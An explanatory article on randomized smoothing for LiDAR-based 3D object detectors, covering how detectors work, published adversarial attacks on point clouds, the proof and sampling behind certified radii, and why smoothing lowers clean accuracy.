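# Randomized smoothing for 3D object detection: how it works and what it costs in clean accuracy

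## What does a 3D object detector do, and how can its input be attacked?

A 3D object detector finds the objects around a sensor and reports each one's type, position, size and orientation. Self-driving cars need one to keep track of other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Many of these cars use LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a point cloud, which is a set of points in 3D space. The detector is a neural network, and even a small deliberate change to its input can cause serious errors.

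Randomized smoothing puts a provable limit on that damage. It runs a network on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and combines the outputs. Researchers developed it for classifiers, which give one label per input, and later adapted it to detectors. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

### From a laser scan to a list of boxes

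A single scan in KITTI, a public driving dataset used in many detection studies, holds about 100,000 points, according to *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness* (Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues, 2025). Each point has three coordinates and a reflected intensity. The points are spread very unevenly. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2018) attributes this to uneven sampling of space, the scanner's limited range, objects that block one another, and the angle from which the scanner views them.

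*SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) describes a detector of the same name that works on such scans, and its stages are typical of a large family. To detect cars, it keeps only the part of the scan up to 70.4 m ahead, 40 m to either side and within a 4 m vertical range. It divides that space into about 1.4 million voxels, small cells measuring 0.2 m by 0.2 m on the ground and 0.4 m in height. A KITTI scan has points in only 5,000 to 8,000 of them. A shift of a few centimetres may move a point near a voxel's border into the next voxel, while a point in the middle can shift that far and remain in the same one.

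A small network then turns the points in each filled voxel into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises them. Further layers combine the features of neighbouring voxels, skipping empty space, which saves a lot of computation. These layers also collapse the vertical dimension, leaving a flat map of features viewed from above.

On this map, SECOND uses about 70,000 anchors, which are template boxes of typical size at fixed places. The anchors for cars are 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.56 m high, and come in two orientations. For each anchor, the network outputs a confidence score and seven corrections that shift, resize and rotate the box to fit an object. Almost all anchors cover empty ground, but several usually fit a real car about equally well, so the raw output contains the same car several times.

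Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. In the classical procedure, as described in *FeatureNMS* (2020), the program goes through the candidate boxes from highest to lowest confidence. It keeps a box if its overlap with every box already kept is below a threshold, commonly 0.5, and discards it otherwise. If two candidates overlap by more than the threshold and have scores of 0.61 and 0.60, a tiny change in the input can reverse their order and change which box is kept.

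The remaining boxes still include many doubtful ones, so a working system also drops those with confidence below some cutoff. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, put the usual cutoff for the planning software in a self-driving car at 0.10 or 0.15. The cutoff is low because missing a pedestrian is worse than handling a few false boxes. The final output is a list whose length varies from scan to scan.

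### Boxes, overlap and average precision

Seven numbers describe each box: the centre (x, y, z), the width, height and length (w, h, l), and the heading angle θ around the vertical axis. Detectors of this kind leave out the other two rotations because road users mostly stay upright. A box turned by 180 degrees fills the same space, but the car in it faces the other way. Yan, Mao and Li therefore trained SECOND with an error measure that treats the two headings alike, and added a separate classifier to tell front from back.

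To judge whether a predicted box A matches a true box B, most benchmarks use intersection over union (IoU), here the volume that both boxes share divided by the volume that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

The IoU equals 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. In three dimensions, the car threshold leaves little room for error. If a predicted box has the dimensions of SECOND's car template and the correct size and heading, a sideways error of 28 cm lowers the IoU to 0.7. If the box is off by a tenth of its size along each axis (39 cm lengthwise, 16 cm sideways and 16 cm in height), the IoU is 0.57 and the detection counts as a miss.

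Average precision (AP) turns these matches into one score per class. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence cutoff raises recall and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall across all cutoffs gives a curve, and AP is the area under it. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over classes. Because AP summarizes all cutoffs but a car has to use one, a detector can keep a decent AP and still lose objects at the cutoff in use.

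KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* scores detectors on 3D overlap and on overlap seen from above, which is more lenient because errors in height don't count. In the comparison published in *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018), SECOND reached an AP of 79.4 for cars, 46.3 for pedestrians and 56.0 for cyclists on the view from above, at the middle of KITTI's three difficulty levels. Small objects are hard to detect even without an attack. Scores from nuScenes, another common driving dataset, are not directly comparable with KITTI's because nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, not by IoU.

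### What an attacker can do to a point cloud

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, usually limited in size, that an attacker designs to make the output wrong. The attacker knows the network's internals in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack.

The attacker's first option is to move points. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, write the scan as points p₁, …, p_N and the attacked scan as p₁ + δ₁, …, p_N + δ_N, where each δᵢ is a small displacement. Their attack repeatedly computes how the detector's error changes as each point moves, shifts each point slightly in the direction that increases the error, and pulls back any point that is more than a limit ε from its original position.

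Zhang, Hou and Yuan limit the change to each point separately. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the same kind of attack with one limit on the ℓ2 norm of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinate changes. The difference matters because many small movements can produce a large norm. If all 100,000 points of a scan move by 1 cm, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is about 3.2 m.

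An attacker can also add or remove points. The notation above does not cover these changes, because an added point has no displacement. They are also the changes an outsider can make with hardware, without touching the vehicle's computer. A roadside laser timed to match the scanner can fake returns from a nonexistent car or drown out those from a real one. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which physical lasers injected up to 4,200 points and produced false detections 51% to 98% of the time on PointPillars and SECOND.

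Without interfering with the sensor, an attacker can also change the scene by placing an object in it or turning a parked car to an unusual angle. Such a change moves many points at once, but a few numbers, such as an angle and an offset, are enough to describe it.

### How well the attacks work

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) reported an early attack using placed objects in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*. They designed a lump less than a metre and a half across to sit on a car's roof, and adjusted its shape until detectors stopped finding the car. The same shape was used for all cars and scenes. It hid about 80% of cars from PIXOR, which detects objects in a view from above. PointPillars missed 57.5% of cars with an object designed against it, and PointRCNN, which works on the raw points, missed 32.3%. A plain round object of the same size had little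 effect, so the attack depended on the object's shape. The tests were simulated on KITTI scans, and a car counted as hidden if no box reached an IoU of 0.7 with it, so a badly placed box also counted as a success for the attacker.

Abraha and colleagues tested much subtler changes on SECOND and on CenterPoint, a newer detector that finds objects by their centres. They trained a small network to disturb the voxel features, with a penalty that kept the disturbances small. On KITTI, the disturbances averaged the equivalent of 0.9 to 2.6 cm at distances of 10 to 30 m. SECOND's AP on KITTI fell by 8.3% overall, with drops of 0.16% for cars, about 13% for pedestrians and about 14% for cyclists. Small objects return few points, so there is less evidence to outweigh the disturbed part. CenterPoint's mAP on nuScenes, weighted by how common each class is, fell by 23.9%. The attack changes data inside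 the network, after the voxel step, which an attacker using a laser or a roof box could not do. The results therefore show how sensitive the detectors are to small changes more than how exposed they are to real attacks.

In 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues ran five attacks on four detectors, two older and two recent. The table shows the percentage of its original AP that each detector lost for cars on nuScenes. It leaves out one white-box attack, which works on the network's features.

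| Detector | Points moved | Points added | Points removed | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (voxels) | 65.5 | 3.9 | 15.1 | −0.1 |
| FocalFormer3D (voxels) | 38.9 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 0.3 |
| PillarNeSt (pillars) | 20.2 | 32.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| PointPillars (pillars) | 10.0 | 85.4 | 25.9 | 0.0 |

No design withstands every attack. Detectors that use voxels lose the most accuracy when an attack moves points, and those that group points into pillars (vertical columns with no division by height) lose the most when an attack adds points. Newer models are not reliably more robust. FocalFormer3D has by far the best clean accuracy of the four on nuScenes, but it still loses well over a third of its AP for cars when an attack moves points.

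Chandorkar and colleagues conclude from the last column that the models are robust to black-box attacks, which seems too strong because the column covers only one attack. *ATLAS*, by Zhang, Panse and colleagues, simulated laser attacks that need no knowledge of the detector, using recordings from Waymo, another driving dataset. Erasing the points in a 20-degree sector around a vehicle hid it in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the detector, and in 100% of cases for CenterPoint. Adding fake cars succeeded at most 54% of the time. The simulation's removal rates come from experiments with real lasers, but nobody has yet confirmed the results for these detectors on hardware.

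### Empirical and certified defences

The two studies of CenterPoint on nuScenes also disagree about how much small shifts reduce its AP for cars. Abraha and colleagues report a drop of 8.9%, while Chandorkar and colleagues report 65.5%. Both figures could be correct, because the attacks differ in method and budget. An attack shows only that the damage can be at least that large, and a better attack may cause more.

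The same problem affects empirical defences, which are those that have held up against the attacks somebody tried. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that simple defences that transform the scan before detection, for instance by flipping it, help little once the attacker knows which transformation is in use, because the attacker can then plan around it. Training on altered examples, which later sections compare with smoothing, does better. When Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR on cars with random objects on their roofs, the success rate of a newly designed attack object fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, with no loss of clean accuracy. This result doesn't show what a more determined attacker could achieve.

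A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can spoil the output, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The threat model specifies exactly which changes the attacker can make, such as "any displacement of the points whose ℓ2 norm is at most r". For a detector, the proof might guarantee that a certain car stays on the list of detected objects, with a box that overlaps the true one by at least a given amount. The proof covers only the changes in the threat model, so a certificate for moved points does not by itself cover added ones.

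For a given threat model, a detector's worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy, which is a lower limit, and its accuracy under the best known attack, which is an upper limit.

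## How do noisy copies of an input give a provable guarantee?

The proof is simplest for a classifier, such as a network f that labels an object as a car, a pedestrian or a cyclist from its points. The input x is a long list of the points' coordinates. If the network is large, nobody can check how every small change to x affects the label. Randomized smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier from f. The new classifier's sensitivity to small changes depends on the added noise, not on the details of the network.

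### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g by

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) denotes independent Gaussian noise on every coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. g(x) is the label that the base classifier f returns most often when it runs repeatedly on x with fresh noise each time. The noise level σ is the same for all inputs.

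Let pA be the probability of the most common label, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up, B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g still returns A for every changed input x + δ, as long as the ℓ2 norm of the change δ is below the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into the matching z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.9987) ≈ 3. Φ⁻¹ has no upper limit, but each further step up requires a probability much closer to 1.

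In practice, most implementations replace pB with 1 − pA, because B cannot receive more than A leaves over. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula then shortens to

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. The radius shrinks to zero as pA approaches one half. Cohen and colleagues observed that the noisy copies that don't get label A usually share a single other label, so the short form gives a radius only slightly smaller than the full formula does.

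The formula does not depend on the design or size of f, so it applies to any network. More noise would strengthen the guarantee if pA stayed the same, but f makes more mistakes on noisier copies, which lowers both pA and clean accuracy.

### Why the guarantee holds

Each noisy copy of x is a point in a space with one dimension for each coordinate of x, and together the copies form a Gaussian cloud centred on x. If an attacker changes x to x + δ, the cloud moves by δ and keeps its shape. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that a small change can alter a whole distribution only slightly, even though it can completely change the output of f at a single point.

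The noise is far larger than the attacks it guards against. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a total ℓ2 norm of about 97, while the certified radii at that noise level stay below 1 in typical experiments. But along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only σ, so the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after a shift by δ depends on the length of δ relative to σ, whatever the number of dimensions.

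The overlap alone gives a rough guarantee. If δ is as long as σ, the two clouds share 62% of their probability. At worst, f returns A everywhere in the remaining 38% of the old cloud and nowhere in the remaining 38% of the new one. If pA = 0.9, the probability of A would then drop to about 0.52, which is still a majority.

The exact worst case is milder. To find it, consider all base classifiers that return A with probability pA on the old cloud, and look for the one that returns A least often on the new cloud. At a position z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

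new(z) / old(z) = exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²))

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. It increases in that direction, so the worst base classifier returns A everywhere behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and another label everywhere in front of it. Any other classifier with the same pA returns A at some positions in front of that boundary. Swapping those for positions behind it that have the same total probability in the old cloud would reduce A's share of the new cloud.

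Statisticians call this exchange argument the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published it in 1933 to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

With a flat boundary, only one dimension matters. Along the direction of δ, and in units of σ, the distance of a noisy copy from x is a standard normal variable. For A to have a share of pA, the boundary must lie at Φ⁻¹(pA). The attack moves the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖/σ, which leaves A with at least

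pA(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example with pA = 0.9 and a change as long as σ, A keeps at least 0.61, compared with 0.52 from the rough argument. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and multiplying by σ gives

σΦ⁻¹(pA(x + δ)) ≥ σΦ⁻¹(pA(x)) − ‖δ‖

So σΦ⁻¹(pA) falls by at most the distance the input moves. It also rises by at most that distance, by the same reasoning in reverse, which makes it a 1-Lipschitz function of the input.

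An attack of size r lowers σΦ⁻¹(pA) by at most r and raises σΦ⁻¹(pB) by at most r, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2r. B therefore cannot overtake A until r reaches half the original gap, which is the certified radius R.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves the Lipschitz property slightly differently, by bounding the slope of Φ⁻¹(pA) at every position. This proof covers the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, not only the share of noisy copies that receive a given label. Median smoothing, the variant that handles the numbers describing a box, relies on this more general result.

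Other certified networks have a Lipschitz limit by design, because each layer can amplify a change by at most a known amount. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a network needs only one run to certify an input. Smoothing needs many runs, but it works with a network that has no useful Lipschitz limit of its own.

### Tightness and earlier bounds

Cohen and colleagues also prove that pA and pB alone cannot certify a radius larger than R. Their proof uses a base classifier that has exactly the required probabilities, but whose smoothed label changes under an attack just longer than R. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes more generally that two base classifiers with the same smoothed probability at x have the same worst-case bound, however much they differ elsewhere.

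For a particular network, the true safe distance can be much larger than R. The two are equal if f is a linear classifier with two classes, since its real boundary is flat. Cohen and colleagues also construct an extreme case where the safe distance is infinite. In one instance of it, the input has a single coordinate, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, about 54% of the noisy copies get the label 1, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving x away from 0 in either direction makes the label 1 more common, so no change to x can alter the smoothed label.

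Noise was a popular heuristic defence before anyone had a proof for it. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues gave the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). They adapted it from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much one person's data can affect a published result, by replacing a person's data with an input coordinate. Li, Chen and colleagues later used Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to obtain a larger certified radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018).

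If A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.24σ, that of Li and colleagues about 0.67σ, and that of Cohen and colleagues 0.84σ. The radius grows only because the proof improves, since the smoothed classifier is the same in all three cases. Cohen and colleagues' bound is tight, so a further gain requires a better base classifier, a different kind of noise or more information about f. In 2019, Salman and colleagues improved the base classifier by training it on attacks against its smoothed version.

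### Estimating the radius from samples

In a space with few dimensions, a computer can calculate the smoothed probabilities almost directly. *Deep Learning at the Intersection* (Pérez, Pérez et al., 2024) does this for a 3D grid of voxels that are either filled or empty. Smoothing then amounts to blurring the grid, and σΦ⁻¹ of the blurred value gives a lower limit on the distance to the nearest surface. A LiDAR scan with 100,000 points has 300,000 position coordinates, which is too many dimensions for a grid to cover, so the only practical option is to estimate pA from random samples.

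The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, called CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and choose the most common label as A.
2. Run f on a large number n of new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get label A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on pA that is valid with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a chosen error rate.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

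The third step uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. If k of the n copies got label A, the bound is the value of pA at which a count of k or more has probability α. If the true pA were lower, a count of k or more would be even less likely.

The second step uses new samples because a label may come first in one set partly by luck, and reusing that set would then overstate the label's probability. Seferis and colleagues present a shorter version that uses one set for both steps. The bias is probably small when one label clearly dominates, but the original proof of the error rate does not apply unchanged. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the two-step procedure as still typical.

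The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α is chosen in advance. The uncertainty comes from the defender's random noise, not from the attack. With α = 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that CERTIFY draws misleading samples and returns a radius that is too large, so 1,000 runs produce at most one false certificate on average. If the samples are not misleading, the certificate covers every attack within the radius at once.

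A stricter error rate α reduces the radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.25, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 0.95 to 0.91.

### How the number of samples limits the radius

Suppose that σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. The true pA may still be slightly below 1. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value p for which pⁿ = α, so

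lower bound on pA = 0.001^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.9931

R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9931) ≈ 0.25 × 2.46 ≈ 0.62

If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound rises to 0.99993 and the radius to about 0.95. The table gives the certified radius for more sample sizes and for the case where 1% of the copies get a different label.

| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
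| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 | 0.58 |

When f returns the same output for every copy, each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the radius than the last. When 1% of the copies give a different output, the radius cannot exceed 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 0.58, and 10,000 copies are enough to get close to that limit. Doubling σ would double every radius in the table if f still returned its most common output as often on the noisier copies.

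On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Cohen and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image. With these settings, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.95, even if every copy gets the same label. They certified the correct label for 25% of the images at a radius of 0.75 and, because of this limit, for none at 1.0.

Seferis and colleagues argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual are enough, with minimal loss. The loss appears larger in the table, where going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 shrinks the radius by about a seventh if 1% of the copies disagree, and by about a third if none do.

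Fixing the required radius R in advance can reduce the number of samples needed. The procedure then only has to test whether pA is above the threshold τ that satisfies σΦ⁻¹(τ) = R. For σ = 0.25 and R = 0.25, the threshold is 0.84. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses confidence sequences for this test. These bounds remain valid however often one checks them, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. The statistical guarantee is the same as with the standard method.

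A fixed threshold also suits models with many outputs. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies one to maps that show which pixels influenced a classifier. The method certifies every pixel whose label has probability above τ, all with the same radius, and abstains on the others.

### Abstention

The procedure abstains when the noisy copies disagree, which avoids unsupported predictions but leaves some inputs without an answer. How often it abstains depends largely on how well the base classifier handles noise. Salman and colleagues measured abstention during certification on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues' best models at a radius of 0.25 abstained on 8% of images, and their best models at radii of 1.0 or more abstained on 29.5%. For models trained with Salman and colleagues' method, the figures were 1.7% at a radius of 0.25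 and between 4.3% and 13.2% at the larger radii.

Predicting only the label, without a radius, requires far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues provide a second procedure for this, PREDICT, which abstains unless A beats B by more than chance could plausibly explain. In their test at σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because the smoothed classifier was wrong on most of the images that PREDICT had abstained on with 100 copies.

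An attacker can exploit this by moving the input near the edge of the certified radius. A is still guaranteed to be the most probable label there, but its probability may be barely above one half, so PREDICT would abstain most of the time. That is only a nuisance for a classifier, but it is a real problem for a vehicle that gets no answer about an object ahead.

The remedy is to require a larger majority. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes certification with an adjustable threshold, where stricter thresholds give smaller radii. For example, guaranteeing that pA stays above 0.6 shrinks the radius by σΦ⁻¹(0.6). With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 agreeing copies, the radius falls from 0.62 to 0.55, and PREDICT with 1,000 copies would then rarely abstain.

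### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. A smoothed classifier that confidently labels a cyclist as a pedestrian may receive a large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that get both the correct label and a certified radius of at least r. They can calculate this for a test set because its correct labels are known, but not for new inputs on the road.

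Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that an attacked input can receive a certificate. The system calculates the radius around the input it receives and cannot detect whether someone has already changed that input. They conclude that certificates may give users a false sense of security.

The guarantee still holds against an attacker with a known limit, even though the objection is right about what a certificate reveals. If the received input has a certified radius of 0.6 and the attacker can change inputs by at most 0.5, the original input is at most 0.5 away from the received one. It therefore lies within the certified radius and has the same smoothed label. The attack did not change the label, although the label may have been wrong from the start. If the attacker's limit is unknown or larger than the radius, the certificate does not rule out a successful attack.

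The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a simple classifier that receives false certificates because of rounding, and proposes a corrected procedure. The paper also points out an unstated assumption that f behaves the same way on every run. A program that returned one label for its first million runs and another afterwards would pass certification and then break its guarantee. Both examples are artificial, but the second is a reason to make sure that the base model keeps no state between noisy copies.

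## Why does smoothing lower accuracy on clean inputs?

Clean accuracy is measured on inputs that no attacker has changed, but smoothing adds noise to those inputs too. The base model makes more mistakes on the noisy copies than on the originals, and the vote corrects only some of those mistakes.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained the following percentages in 2019. The columns on the right give certified accuracy at each radius.

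| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 makes it possible to certify radii of 2 and 3, but it lowers clean accuracy by 23 points and also lowers certified accuracy at the small radius of 0.5.

Both effects follow from the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). When pA is 0.9, doubling σ enlarges the radius only if pA stays above 0.74. If the noise makes another label more likely than the correct one, the smoothed classifier is wrong. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on how fast pA falls as the noise grows.

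### Training only on clean inputs

In a high-dimensional space, almost no noisy copies lie close to the original. Cohen and colleagues point out that noisy and clean images therefore form two sets with almost no overlap, so a network trained on clean images may never have learned to handle noisy ones.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, smoothed such networks without retraining them. On ImageNet, accuracy for the median class fell from 78% without smoothing to 10% at σ = 0.25. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, accuracy was zero for eight of the ten classes.

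The usual remedy is noise-augmented training, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to the training inputs. Cohen and colleagues found that it works best when the training noise matches the noise used for smoothing, and that too little training noise is worse than too much. The ImageNet figures above are for models trained this way.

Training with noise also makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) estimated how steeply a network's outputs can change near an input. For ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, the estimate fell from 235 without training noise to 27 with σ = 0.12 and 3.8 with σ = 1.0.

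The drawback is that the owner has to retrain the model. The guarantee covers any classifier, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* notes that a useful certified radius usually requires a base model trained to handle noise, and most ready-made networks are not.

### Detail that the noise hides

Training cannot restore detail lost to noise. Suppose two equally likely inputs with different labels are a distance D apart. The best guess from a single noisy copy is the label of the nearer input, and this guess is wrong with probability Φ(−D/(2σ)). For D = 1, the error rate is 2% at σ = 0.25, 16% at σ = 0.5 and 31% at σ = 1.0.

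In this simple case, the majority vote still gives each input its own label, and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/(2σ))) = D/2 at every noise level. No classifier could guarantee a larger radius around both inputs, because they are only D apart. Real inputs have many neighbours with other labels, so wrong votes can outnumber correct ones.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without the vote. It used a classifier with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary images and placed a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of it. On single copies that had been noised and then denoised, accuracy was 84.9% at σ = 0.25, 71.6% at σ = 0.5 and 50.8% at σ = 1.0. The vote recovered only a few points at the two lower noise levels, reaching 88.1% and 77.0%, and nothing at the highest, where accuracy was 49.5%.

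The defender still has the clean input, which contains the missing detail. Averaging 100 noisy copies before running the base model would restore most of that detail. But the noise in the model's input would then have a standard deviation of σ/10, so the factor σ in the certified radius would also shrink to a tenth.

### Class regions that vanish in the vote

A base classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, one or more for each label. Take the simplest small region, an interval that extends a distance a to either side of its centre. An input at the centre keeps its label only if more than half of its noisy copies land inside the interval, which requires

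a > 0.674σ

The table shows what happens at the centre of an interval with a = 1 as the noise grows. The last column gives the radius that CERTIFY, the sampling procedure described earlier, would typically return.

| σ | Copies that keep the label (%) | Exact certified radius | Radius from 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100.0 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 99.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 95.4 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
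| 1.00 | 68.3 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 1.25 | 57.6 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.50 | 49.5 | label lost | label lost |

At low noise, the number of samples limits the certified radius, so more noise increases it. Above about σ = 0.25, pA falls faster than σ rises, so more noise reduces the radius. The region where the smoothed classifier assigns the label shrinks little at first, then rapidly. It extends 0.93 from the centre at σ = 1 and 0.48 at σ = 1.4, and disappears once σ exceeds 1.48.

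Smoothing lowers clean accuracy at corners, bulges and thin strips of a decision region, where a noisy copy of an input is more likely to leave the region than to stay in it. Flat boundaries cause no loss. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes none of its labels at any noise level, because more than half of a Gaussian distribution centred on an input always lies on the same side of a flat boundary as the input.

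Mohapatra and colleagues prove that every bounded region shrinks once σ is large enough. They also study cone-shaped regions, which extend without limit from a tip. The tip retreats in proportion to σ, and it retreats farthest in narrow cones. In 25 dimensions, for an input on the cone's axis, the certified radius is at most 84% of the true distance to the base classifier's boundary when the cone's half-angle is 80 degrees, and at most 49% when it is 10 degrees.

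### The effect of dimension

A round region must be much larger in high dimensions to survive smoothing. The length of the noise is close to σ√d in d dimensions, so a ball keeps its label at the centre only if its radius exceeds about σ√d. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, a ball of radius 1 disappears at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. For a 224 by 224 colour image and σ = 0.25, the ball would need a radius of about 97.

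A class region can meet this requirement even though certified radii for such images rarely exceed 3, because the region is not a ball. Most random changes to a picture of a bird leave it a picture of a bird, so the region extends very far in most directions. If it is narrow in only k directions and unlimited in the others, only the noise in those k directions matters, and a half-width of about σ√k is enough.

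Mohapatra and colleagues derive a practical limit on σ for class regions that fit inside a ball. Pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so a ball of radius √d/2 contains all images. If a class region also fits inside this ball, no input can be certified for that class once σ exceeds 0.707, whatever the dimension d. The approximation σ√d gives a lower limit of about 0.5. However, Cohen and colleagues certified a third of their ImageNet test images at a radius of 1.0 with σ = 1.0. The class regions of their networks must therefore extend well beyond the range of valid pixel values, so the limit does not apply to them.

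Higher resolution adds both coordinates and evidence about the same object. Averaging each square of four pixels halves the noise's standard deviation, so an image with twice the width and height tolerates twice the σ and, as Cohen and colleagues prove, can receive twice the certified radius. But changing every pixel by the same amount also produces twice the ℓ2 norm in the larger image, so the certificate covers the same visible change as before.

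Dimension is a more serious obstacle if the attacker may change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount ε, because the ℓ2 norm of the attack can then reach ε√d. For the image above and a change of 8 brightness steps out of 255, that is about 12, far beyond the radii in Cohen et al.'s experiments. Mohapatra et al. cite three papers from 2020 (Yang et al., Blum et al. and Kumar et al.) that prove limits on combining accuracy and certification in smoothing. Blum et al. address exactly this kind of attack on high-dimensional images.

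### Unequal losses between classes

Smoothing shrinks small and narrow regions most, so it hurts some classes more than others. Mohapatra and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with noise-augmented training at the same σ. In the last column of the table, wrongly labelled images count as having a radius of zero.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class (%) | Accuracy, best class (%) | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
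|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 1.80 | 0.32 |

Cats were among the worst affected, with 22% accuracy at σ = 1.0 in one run, compared with 68% for ships. The radius for correctly labelled images keeps growing as noise increases, so reporting it alone would suggest steady progress. But the average radius over all images peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0.

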